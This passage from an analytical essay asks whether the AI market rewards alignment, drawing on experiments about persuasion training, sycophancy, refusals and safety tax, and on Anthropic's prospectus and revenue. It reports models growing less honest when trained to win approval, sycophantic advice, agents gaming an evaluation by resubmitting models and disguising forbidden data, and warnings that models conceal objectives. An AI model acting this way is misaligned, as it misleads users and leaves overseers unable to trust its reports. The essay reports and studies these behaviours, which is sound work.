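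Bostrom recommends, under many of the assumptions he tries, moving quickly to very capable AI and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. That may be the wrong order if models are dangerous inside the laboratory. His calculation also leaves out everyone not yet born. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum, he stressed that a complete judgement would need to include other important factors. Extinction would also prevent all future lives, so someone who gives those future lives much weight should accept a longer delay for a smaller reduction in risk.

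Economists have studied similar decisions without assuming that AI will end ageing. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model a technology whose dangers society learns about over time. The best policy in their model is to adopt the technology gradually, usually speeding up later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress can justify slower adoption. The model concerns how quickly businesses use a technology, so it supports caution over deployment more directly than a limit on training. Gan also cites Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), who find that a speed limit that adapts to new evidence gives the best worst-case guarantee when nobody knows how the dangers will come to light.

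A slowdown at the frontier would also leave many of AI's benefits available. Semafor's columnist argues that existing capabilities are enough for years of innovation and economic growth once companies have built the data centres to use them. The Institute for Progress, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, proposes that if automated AI research crosses a danger threshold, companies should have incentives to move computing power and staff into new applications or safety research. Customers might then get more from AI in the short run. They would still have to wait for benefits that require a more capable model, which may be the only ones that matter to someone with an incurable disease.

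### Who would control the brakes

An international body able to stop AI development everywhere would have enormous power. Carlsmith counts this among his greatest concerns about restraint, along with the danger of giving ground to authoritarian governments. The problem worsens if the body also approves new systems, because countries would probably have to share algorithms and other secrets with one another for it to judge whether a system was safe. Development could end up in one joint project, and whoever controlled it would have no competitor to limit them. OpenAI argues that preserving competition between companies helps prevent such concentration, though preserving competition also serves its commercial interest.

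A general slowdown might also protect today's leading companies. Anthropic and OpenAI would keep their customers and their lead while smaller rivals faced new rules, and critics accuse them of wanting this. How serious the problem is depends on how the rules are designed. A rule that applied only above a high capability threshold would weaken the leaders' advantage by leaving smaller companies free to catch up, whereas a fixed cost for every developer would strengthen it.

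A race can also concentrate power. If AI systems that improve one another give the leading company or country a lead that nobody else can overcome, the winner will answer to no one, and governments will have had less time to prepare. Carlsmith's worry therefore applies most strongly to a strict global regime with authority over every new system. It applies much less to evaluators working inside several competing companies, or to a waiting period that all of them observe, although these measures would also slow development much less.

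## Controlled experiments: what users reward and what alignment costs

The market claim and the pacing claim both depend on how strongly users reward alignment, how much aligning a model reduces its capability, and how much extra effort can improve alignment. These quantities are hard to observe, but experiments have measured parts of all three. Most of the experiments on users involve consumers, or language models imitating consumers, in short exchanges, so their results apply more to the market for chatbots than to the market for agents.

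### Training models to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether competing for approval makes a model behave better or worse. They had two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronic products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. The model wrote competing versions for each product, candidate or story. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different personas, who commented on the versions and picked the one they preferred.

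One method trained the model to write more like the winning version, and a second, text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's comments. The models had instructions to stay truthful. GPT-4o then checked messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or stories for faults such as claims unsupported by the source material. The table gives some results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean the trained model did no better than the untrained one.

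| Task and fault | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Faulty messages before training | Faulty messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
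| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Competition usually made the models less honest, though Llama's social media posts became more accurate. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled, adding about three false posts per hundred. In one example, a post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 instead of at least 78.

The paper's abstract makes the results look clearer than they are. It combines figures from different models, pairing Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% increase in disinformation. It also reports a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, which is Llama's change from 2.28% to 2.60%. GPT-4o checked each set of messages three times, and its results for the untrained Llama ranged from 1.76% to 2.54%, so this rise could easily be noise.

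El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar attributes instead of life stories. Of the 20 combinations of model, training method and fault, 18 got worse with the life-story audience and 13 with the demographic one. On average, misrepresentation and populist rhetoric increased with both audiences, but election disinformation did not increase with the demographic one.

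The models' gains in persuasiveness seem to carry over to people. In 925 comparisons of product descriptions, human participants preferred the trained Llama's version 520 times, or 56%. But they never received the products. A real customer who ordered a silicone watch case and got something else could return it and complain. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabrications that a simulated audience cannot detect.

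In the sales task, the AI developer's customer is the seller, who may want a more persuasive model even if shoppers suffer. If Llama's figures are accurate, a seller who earns $5 per sale and makes 1,000 pitches against a rival with the untrained model would gain about 59 sales from training, worth $297, and make about three more misleading pitches. Training would be profitable unless each additional misleading pitch cost the seller more than about $93 in refunds, fines or lost reputation. If the rival trained its model too, each seller would be back to half the sales, and shoppers would get more misleading pitches from both.

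Developers can limit this. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the service rejected the election task, but they met no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

### Flattery and refusals

A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared people's reactions to sycophantic and non-sycophantic advice about conflicts with others. In two of its studies, participants rated the sycophantic model's responses as better, trusted the model more and said they were more likely to use it again. They were also less willing to repair the conflict. An exploratory analysis suggests one reason is that the sycophantic answers mentioned the other person or that person's point of view less often.

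This is a problem for the market claim because users put more trust in the less trustworthy model. Some of the harm also fell on someone outside the conversation, who had no say in the user's choice of model. That model's advantage might fade as users gain more experience with it, and OpenAI had already withdrawn a sycophantic version of GPT-4o earlier that year. But a user whose relationships slowly get worse may never blame the chatbot.

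When a model refuses a request, by contrast, it displeases the user to behave as its developer intends. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to their request and choose the better one or declare a tie. He hand-labelled 3,500 answers, trained a classifier on them that was right 88% of the time, and applied it to 49,938 pairs of answers.

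| Type of answer | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Raises an ethical concern but does the task | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Refuses for technical reasons | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Refuses for ethical reasons | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against ordinary answers. Voters didn't seem to mind hearing about ethics, since answers that mentioned an ethical concern and then helped did as well as ordinary ones. They objected to getting no help, especially when the stated reason was ethical rather than a lack of ability. The penalty was smaller when the request was clearly sensitive, such as one involving something illegal, or when the refusal was detailed and addressed what the user had asked.

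Requests that provoke refusals differ from other requests, so the votes cannot isolate the effect of refusing. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, came closer by using the fact that chatbot replies are partly random, so the same model may refuse one person's request and answer a nearly identical one from someone else. He used two large collections of real conversations to compare how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer. He included only requests that a moderation tool rated as at least slightly risky, and adjusted for their content and risk score.

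The data covered 15 models, some in two samples of users. Of the 13 combinations of model and sample with precise enough estimates, refusals drove users away in seven. The effect ranged from 2.9 percentage points for GPT-4o in one sample to 17.4 points for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect. For GPT-4.1-mini, the estimated effect was 0.2 points, and an effect above 0.7 points was unlikely. GPT-4o's effect was much larger in a sample of general users than in one selected for risky requests, which suggests that the effect depends on the users as well as the model.

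The method assumes that no remaining difference between two nearly identical requests affects both whether the model refuses and whether the user continues, but a phrase intended to trick the model might do so. Sending another message is also a crude sign of satisfaction. Users appeared more likely to continue after GPT-3.5-turbo refused them, although the estimate was very uncertain. Kireyev attributes this to persistent people retrying the request. He measured only whether people stayed in the conversation, so a frustrated user who gave up and returned the next day counts as a loss, while one who argued with the model and then cancelled a subscription does not.

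Developers can reduce users' dissatisfaction with refusals by refusing more skilfully. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a user study of different ways to refuse, found that flat refusals got the worst reactions and partial help got the least bad ones. How the model responded explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found its behaviour, while the user's intent explained less than 0.1%.

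These studies do not show that users dislike alignment in general. Some refusals are mistakes that the developer would also regret, and a better-aligned model would make fewer of them. User preferences and alignment still conflict when a refusal is correct and the user wants the answer anyway.

### What people would pay for

In a choice experiment, people choose between products that differ in price and other features, and researchers use the choices to estimate how much people value each feature. Jennifer Zou ran one with 1,999 American users of AI assistants for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026). Each user chose six times between two hypothetical subscription plans and could decline both. The plans differed in price, whether people might review conversations, whether the company trained models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored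 content.

Participants valued a guarantee against human review at $11.20 a month. Avoiding sponsored answers was worth $6.46, and keeping conversations out of training was worth $2.97. The value of preventing human review rose from $9.45 for non-sensitive tasks to $15.24 for highly sensitive ones. Price was still the most common main reason for a choice, at 38%.

These sums are large relative to a typical subscription, but participants didn't have to pay them. More than 80% said they were concerned about how companies used their conversations, yet only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% didn't know whether their assistant's developer trained on what they wrote. The hypothetical plans also stated their privacy terms plainly, so participants didn't have to look them up or decide whether to believe them.

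Zou also asked which companies' assistants people trusted. Among participants who ranked both, 59% placed Anthropic's Claude above ChatGPT, although ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of users and Claude for only 7%. Of Claude's users, 76% ranked it among the three they trusted most, compared with 41% of people who knew of it but didn't use it. Using Claude may build trust, or people who already trust it may be more likely to try it, and Zou's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

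*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) reports an experiment in which 610 people made decisions with money at stake. They used a simulated online shop that offered AI personalisation, bargained with an algorithmic seller, and then said how much they would pay for a label that perfectly revealed whether future AI systems handled data safely. On average they offered somewhat more than the label was worth to them in theory. Uncertainty about data risks discouraged people from adopting the AI, so a provider could gain customers by paying for verification.

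That result is more favorable to the market claim than the skin-image and loan experiment by Erlei and colleagues, in which many people failed to use reliable AI systems even when they could identify them. But a perfect label is much easier to sell than an imperfect audit. Neither Zou nor *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* measured what people would pay for an agent that was less likely to deceive them or exceed its instructions. Data protection is a reasonable comparison because users usually can't observe it either, but it mainly benefits the person who pays for it.

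### What safety training does to capability

If customers will pay only a little for alignment, the amount of capability a developer must give up for it matters a great deal. In OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT research, people preferred a small model trained on human feedback to a much larger one without that training, but the trained model's scores fell on some benchmarks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes later work in which such training made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and general questions. Combining the parameters of different models limited the damage most, but a slight loss remained.

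In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied three models trained to reason at length before answering, each with 32 billion parameters and all built from the same base model. They trained the models further on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests. One set of examples contained a short fixed thought followed by a direct refusal, and the other, SafeChain, contained long reasoning. They then measured accuracy on GPQA, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, and the share of 1,000 harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

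| Model | Accuracy, no safety training | Accuracy, direct refusals | Accuracy, SafeChain | Harmful answers, no safety training | Harmful answers, direct refusals | Harmful answers, SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 55.6% | 40.4% | 54.6% | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% |
| LIMO | 49.5% | 34.9% | 41.4% | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

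The direct refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but they reduced accuracy by more than most customers would accept. The base model had scored 40.4% on GPQA before its reasoning training, so s1.1 lost more accuracy than that training had added. SafeChain reduced both harmful answers and accuracy by less on s1.1, removing about four percentage points of harmful answers for each point of accuracy lost, compared with 2.6 for direct refusals. With LIMO, SafeChain reduced accuracy by eight points and did not reduce harmful answers.

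Part of this tax comes from undoing damage that capability training caused. The base model gave harmful answers to 16.7% of the requests, and reasoning training raised this to between 29.5% and 60.4%. A developer that speeds up capability work may therefore need more safety work just to make its model as safe as it was before.

However, the training was much simpler than what a large laboratory would use. It came after the reasoning training and included no ordinary reasoning problems. Including some might have helped the models keep their skills. The measure of harm is also questionable. One request classed as harmful asked for "the f word" in Spanish, and a customer learning the language might see a refusal as a fault. Huang and colleagues did not measure how often the models refused harmless requests.

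The SafeChain paper reported that training on its dataset improved reasoning on some benchmarks. Huang and colleagues found that it lowered s1.1's scores on all three benchmarks they used, but the distilled DeepSeek model lost only one point on GPQA. SafeChain's examples came from a larger model in the DeepSeek family, and Huang and colleagues suggest that safety examples do less damage when they resemble the model's own writing. The distilled DeepSeek model also gained less safety than s1.1 did, so its small loss does not establish that the tax can disappear.

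Research in 2026 has concentrated on reducing the safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several approaches, including shortening the reasoning in safety examples and freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning during safety training. *SAVeR²* (2026) selects examples of moderate difficulty, then rewards the model for answers that a program can verify. It claims to improve safety without reducing general capability. It defines the tax as J₀ − J if a model's reasoning performance falls from J₀ before safety training to J afterwards, and as zero otherwise. A rise in performance would be the negative alignment tax that some people expect. The definition leaves out computing costs, researchers' time and any delay to the product, so a model with no tax in this sense could still have taken its developer months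 of extra work.

A comparison of 32 finished models by researchers at Huawei, *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), is also encouraging. The three models that best resisted attempts to make them misbehave were all reasoning models, two of them open models from OpenAI and one from Alibaba, so strong reasoning and resistance to attack can evidently exist in the same model. But the comparison doesn't show how well these models would have reasoned without safety training, which a developer would need to know to decide how much of it to do.

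### AI systems that do alignment research

Even if safety training reduces capability today, more research could find methods that reduce it less. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents can do some of that research. Kirchner works at Anthropic and Chen was in its fellowship programme, so the company has an interest in the result. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to fix ten known failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and being tricked by users into breaking their rules.

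Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and sent it for testing. It could then see its score and what the other agents had tried. The score was the geometric mean of the progress on three to five benchmarks, where 0% is the untrained model's result and 100% is perfect. For example, a method that closed 60%, 30% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 26%. A method would score zero if it made no progress on at least one benchmark. The system rejected methods that significantly reduced performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

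For all ten failures, the best method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and in most of the automated conversations designed to provoke misconduct. But the improvements were often far from complete. In the tests of which parts of the system mattered, the full system closed only 23% to 29% of the gap for sycophancy. Improvements from training against a single benchmark did not generalise. If customers compared models by one published safety score, developers could therefore raise that score without making the models much safer.

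Twenty-eight human researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not test and refine their ideas, and on three of the seven failures no human proposal both passed the capability check and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck may have raised its score. If every method's true score were 20% and the measurements typically varied by three points, the best of 150 would score about 28%.

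The cost difference is easier to interpret. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and a researcher cost $150. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the chips, while one researcher working for eight hours would cost $1,200. Starting agents from a human proposal did not improve their results, so researchers may contribute most by choosing the failures and building the tests.

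In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 helped align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5's best version of the model scored 65% on an automated audit, using only about 2,400 training examples. The model Anthropic released scored 72%. However, Sonnet 5 had tried to improve the score on this same kind of audit, which covered only the ten failures, while Anthropic's full training has to prevent many others.

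A monitor also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a higher score by chance. Some tried to disguise forbidden training data to get it past the reviewer. None of this affected the methods that Chen and colleagues reported, but they warn that an agent more determined to earn a high score could manipulate the evaluation. If such agents did most of a developer's safety research, the developer might believe that alignment was catching up when it was not.

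Cheap alignment research could further shorten the competitive lead a developer gains from a better method, because rivals can run similar agents and Chen and colleagues have published their code.

The experiment suggests that a few extra weeks for alignment work could be productive when researchers already know what to fix and how to measure it. But the most worrying failures may be rare, or appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each attempted fix would take much longer to test. Chen and colleagues expect that alignment may then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. A slowdown in capability work would then be more necessary, but each month of it would achieve less.

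### From single conversations to companies that buy agents

A person who rates one conversation can notice flattery or a refusal, but will hardly ever encounter a rare harm. In the earlier example, one agent took a harmful action in 0.5% of its tasks and the other in 0.05%. If 1,000 people each gave the first agent one task, about five would experience a harmful action. With the second agent, probably one or none would, so the average ratings would hardly differ. A company that gave each agent 20,000 tasks a month would face about 100 harmful actions from the first and 10 from the second, and would have good reason to care about the difference. Consumer experiments may therefore underestimate how much large businesses that keep good records reward reliability.

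The person using a model is also often not the one paying for it. A bank may want its customer service agent to refuse requests that customers want granted, so a refusal that loses a vote on Chatbot Arena could help win a contract. Kireyev points out that refusals can also drive users away from businesses that deploy models, particularly companion and role-play apps. The commercial value of a cautious model probably varies by industry more than any average from public chat logs can show.

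In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) found that language models acting as judges rate ethical refusals much more favourably than people do. A developer that tested its refusals on simulated users would therefore underestimate how many real users they annoyed. El and Zou also note that a simulated audience may prefer text in its own style. But they argue that simulation could become realistic if people let AI assistants shop for them, because the assistants would then be the audience. An AI buyer might reward caution more than a human consumer would, and it might also be easier for another AI to manipulate.

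A closer test of the market claim would randomly assign similar companies equally capable agents with different rates of misconduct, then record which contracts they renewed. The trial would have to be long and include large customers, because a firm that gave an agent 20 tasks a month would expect to see about one harmful action a year from the worse agent and about one every eight years from the better one, even if it noticed them all.

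## What the market has rewarded so far

Businesses have already spent tens of billions of dollars on AI models, and their purchases are the closest available substitute for such a trial. The most detailed record is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, which the company had to submit before it could sell shares to the public. US securities law makes a company liable for material misstatements and omissions in a prospectus, so the filing deserves more weight than an interview or a blog post.

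However, shareholders who lose money can sue a company for leaving out a risk but can hardly sue it for exaggerating one, so lawyers include every risk they can think of. A warning that something "could" happen is therefore weak evidence that it will. Statements of belief about the future are also hard to sue over. The most reliable parts of a prospectus are the figures for revenue and customers.

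### The prospectus on safety and sales

In a September draft of its IPO filing, Anthropic said it believes that building reliable, trustworthy and secure AI is a collective responsibility and that "the market will reward it" (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). This is a forecast, and the draft also described the returns on safety investment as unclear.

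Anthropic did not disclose what it spends on safety research. Wang and Soni note that earlier in September it had put safety work's share of its AI research computing at about 6%, based on one sample week in July. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) puts its total computing and infrastructure costs at $8.95 billion for the first half of the year. If that week was typical, computing for safety research cost at most about $540 million in those six months, or 3% of revenue, and probably much less, because the total includes the cost of serving customers. Even a modest preference for safe models among customers could repay that sum. The estimate leaves out salaries and any sales Anthropic lost by being careful, which may cost it more.

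The prospectus also contains the opposite concern, that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to competitors without similar constraints, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) adds that the measures may affect revenue growth and that the company disclosed one delay they had already caused. But Anthropic also warns of product liability and reputational harm if its models do damage. So it told investors that it could lose money through too much caution or too little, but did not estimate either loss.

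Wang and Soni report that Anthropic attributes customers' usage, and hence its revenue, to new models, and considers continual releases part of staying at the frontier. According to Yeni Şafak, models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter.

The 80% figure is weak evidence that customers care mainly about capability, because fast growth alone would produce most of it. Revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter of 2026 and 45% in the third, so third-quarter revenue was about 3.6 times first-quarter revenue. If every first-quarter customer had kept spending the same amount on the same old models, and only the additional business had gone to new ones, new models would still have brought in 72% of the third-quarter total. A customer who trusts Anthropic and moves to each new Claude model as it appears also counts towards the 80%.

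The figure is better evidence about the cost of going slowly. A developer that released nothing for six months would depend for revenue on older models, the kind that now bring in less than a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. Some customers would presumably stay with those models if nothing newer existed, but rivals would probably offer something newer.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to win through capability. He thinks Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. He also expects it to accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but to slow down only if the whole industry does. He thinks the company downplays both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety in the filing because it wants to look as normal as possible. As a public benefit corporation,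 Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. Its directors can therefore approve unprofitable safety work, so their approval does not show that customers reward it.

### Revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI

Before the filing, outsiders knew Anthropic's revenue mainly from press reports of its run rate, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The table separates those reports from the company's own accounts.

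| Period | Company | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | OpenAI | $3.7 billion in revenue | Reuters report |
| December 2024 | Anthropic | Run rate of nearly $1 billion | Unnamed sources |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Run rate of $2 billion, or $1.4 billion | Unnamed sources for the first figure; a magazine profile for the second |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Run rate of $3 billion | Unnamed sources |
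| July 2025 | Anthropic | Run rate of nearly $4.5 billion | The same profile |
| 2025 | OpenAI | More than $12 billion in revenue | Reuters report of the company's forecast |
| 2025 | Anthropic | $4.6 billion in revenue | Press summary of its reported results |
| January to June 2026 | Anthropic | $16.3 billion in revenue | Prospectus |
| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | $17.0 billion in revenue | Quarterly results |

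The figures from unnamed sources come from a Reuters report summarised in Silicon UK's *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business* (2025), and the profile is Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025). The two sources give different figures for March but seem broadly right. Interpolating between the Reuters figures and the July figure gives revenue of about $1.1 billion for the first half of 2025, close to the $1.16 billion in the prospectus.

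If OpenAI met its forecast for 2025, it earned at least 2.6 times as much as Anthropic that year. By June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) ranked Anthropic ahead of OpenAI in the AI race. OpenAI's shares do not trade publicly, and Yeni Şafak reports that the company plans to list them no earlier than 2027. OpenAI therefore does not have to publish accounts like Anthropic's, so comparisons between the two companies in 2026 remain uncertain.

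Anthropic is the company best known for caution, and its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, so caution evidently did not prevent fast growth. Crediting caution with that growth would require evidence that a less careful company with the same products would have grown more slowly.

### Why customers chose Claude

The other explanations are strong. Axios credits Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers. In 2025, Silicon UK named code generation as a source of strong demand, and Amodei told Big Technology that most of the company's revenue came from businesses building Claude into their products. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* says that Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, spread among large companies because it supports reasoning over many steps of software development.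 Some of those companies later cut back on it because of the cost.

PitchBook (2026), which analyzes companies for investors, considered capability when it scored how well Anthropic could defend its position against competitors. It cited SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test on which Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%. A business that wanted the better model for programming had a good reason to buy Claude even if it had never heard of Anthropic's safety research.

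Alignment may still have contributed to that performance, since if an agent does what customers meant, they would probably just call it good at programming. We can infer little from this about whether they would pay to prevent rare or hidden misconduct.

Customers' spending on Claude has grown quickly, but that doesn't necessarily mean they trust Anthropic more. The Indian Express reports a net revenue retention rate of about 900%, so a group of customers who spent $100 on Claude a year earlier now spend about $900, after subtracting everyone who left or cut back. PitchBook had estimated 140% in June, and 170% at most. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that many customers have no long contract and can stop buying at any time, so most of the money came from customers who could have left and were evidently satisfied enough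 to stay. But customers mostly pay according to how much text the models process, and an agent that works for hours processes far more than a chatbot that answers a question, so a customer's spending could grow ninefold through heavier use alone.

Muppidi and Hirsch also report that five customers, whom Anthropic did not name, supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is about $8.3 billion, or an average of $1.7 billion each. By the earlier estimate, checking enough tasks to show that an agent does harm in fewer than 0.05% of them would cost $180,000. A customer of this size could easily afford that test for every new model. These five could probably choose suppliers by measured alignment, if any buyers do, but their reasons for choosing Anthropic are not public.

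Measuring alignment may become harder even for the best-funded buyer. In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) reports a warning that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so Anthropic's ability to measure alignment "may decline". A developer that cannot measure its models' alignment will struggle to use it as a selling point.

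The third quarter of 2026 is a rough test of what keeps customers. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 45% partly because Claude had become worse in practice relative to its rivals. People disliked three successive Opus models, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that demand is seasonal. Anthropic's reputation for safety did not prevent the slowdown, which suggests that many customers respond quickly to product quality. But revenue still grew by almost half in a quarter when the product was comparatively weak. Trust may have helped, but so may habit, the cost of rebuilding software around another model, or general growth in demand for AI.

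Mowshowitz's list also includes "data retention issues" with Anthropic's Fable models, which look more like a problem of trust than of capability. This fits the finding in Zou's choice experiment that people value control over their data. The market may therefore punish companies for losing this kind of trust but not others.

### Prices and open models

If buyers strongly valued trustworthiness, a trustworthy developer should be able to charge more than its rivals for equally capable models. Most prices have fallen sharply. Yeni Şafak cites Morningstar data showing that the price of processing text with AI fell 97%, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026. OpenAI cut its prices by 80% in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. The smaller cut suggests that Anthropic had some power to keep its prices up, although the two cuts may not have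 covered comparable models.

Open models, which anyone can download and run, put the most pressure on prices. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that they trail closed models by about four months, and the Chinese company Moonshot sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. On Vercel, a platform developers use to build and run applications, open models' share of text traffic rose from 13% in April to more than half in August. Their main attraction was probably price. Buyers may have thought them trustworthy enough for the work, or may not have considered the question.

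Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the money spent on Vercel but processed less than half of the text. Its customers therefore paid, on average, at least about twice as much per unit of text as other providers' customers. If Anthropic processed a quarter of the text, they paid about six times as much.

This is the best market evidence that buyers will pay extra for something Anthropic offers. But Vercel's customers are software developers, and Claude was especially good at programming, so most of the premium could be for capability. To find the premium for alignment, one would have to compare Claude with a model that does the same work equally well. Suppose a customer pays $10 for Claude, $5 for a weaker open model and $9 for a closed rival that matches Claude on the customer's own tasks. Only the $1 difference between Claude and the closed rival could be a premium for trust, and even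 that might be explained by speed, technical support or the effort of switching.

The split between traffic and spending also fits the earlier calculation, in which the best purchase depended on the cost of a harmful action. Buyers may use cheap models for work that is easy to check or redo, and expensive ones for work where an error matters. If so, demand for reliability would be growing in one part of the market while price decided purchases in the rest. The Vercel shares cannot confirm this, because buyers would send both hard tasks and dangerous tasks to the expensive model.

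Changes in the capability lead could help separate the explanations. Yeni Şafak notes that among the paid models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, none has stayed in the lead for long. Reputations for safety stay much the same when the lead changes. If spending follows the new leader within weeks, then, customers are mainly buying capability, whereas if most of it stays where it was, the reason must be trust or inertia. Anthropic's weak third quarter is one such episode, and it offers some support for both explanations.

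The four-month lag of open models also matters to anyone who wants a frontier developer to slow down alone. If a company stopped improving its models for four months, open models would be close to its own at a fraction of the price. Unless customers would pay a premium for its models' alignment, the company would lose much of its income just when it wanted to spend more on safety.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

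Sales figures reflect both trust and capability, so the most useful evidence comes from events that changed a company's reputation but not its models. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for all lawful purposes, because these would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated Anthropic a national security risk. Nolan recounts that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. A divided appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

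Anthropic lost a very large customer by keeping its safety limits. The company warns in its prospectus that the dispute could also lead other customers to delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach treats the episode as an example of what a company can lose by enforcing safety limits, and thinks that safety will most likely continue to constrain Anthropic's ability to compete.

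Consumers seemed to react the other way. Claude climbed Apple's App Store charts during the dispute, which suggests that some people approved of the refusal. But weeks of headlines would have made Claude better known even to people with no opinion about military AI, and others may have downloaded it to protest against the government.

Downloads also bring in little money by Anthropic's standards. If the dispute led a million more people to install the app and 5% of them subscribed at $20 a month, the new subscriptions would bring in $12 million a year. By the growth rates above, Anthropic earned about that much every six hours in the first quarter of 2026.

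Total revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the ban, so the dispute did not ruin the business. New models and new uses for agents were increasing revenue so quickly that the dispute might have raised or lowered it by several percentage points without anyone being able to tell.

The dispute was also narrower than alignment, because it concerned Anthropic's refusal to allow certain uses that a customer wanted. The government did not accuse Claude of misbehaving, and Anthropic did not offer a more reliable model than its rivals. A bank choosing a payment agent might be reassured that Anthropic kept its word under pressure, but it might also worry that Anthropic could one day forbid something the bank needed.

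Investors did not visibly punish Anthropic when it gave up a different safety commitment that same month, its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that the company was valued at $380 billion when it dropped the pledge and $965 billion when it began the paperwork for its listing. Tech Trenches does not claim that one caused the other. The rise still makes it harder to argue that investors valued the pledge highly, although revenue was growing so fast that the valuation could have risen even if investors had counted the change against the company.

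### OpenAI after July 2026

The Hugging Face attack gave customers a reason to trust OpenAI less, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI and others in the third quarter. If customers had acted on that reason, Anthropic should have gained business at OpenAI's expense.

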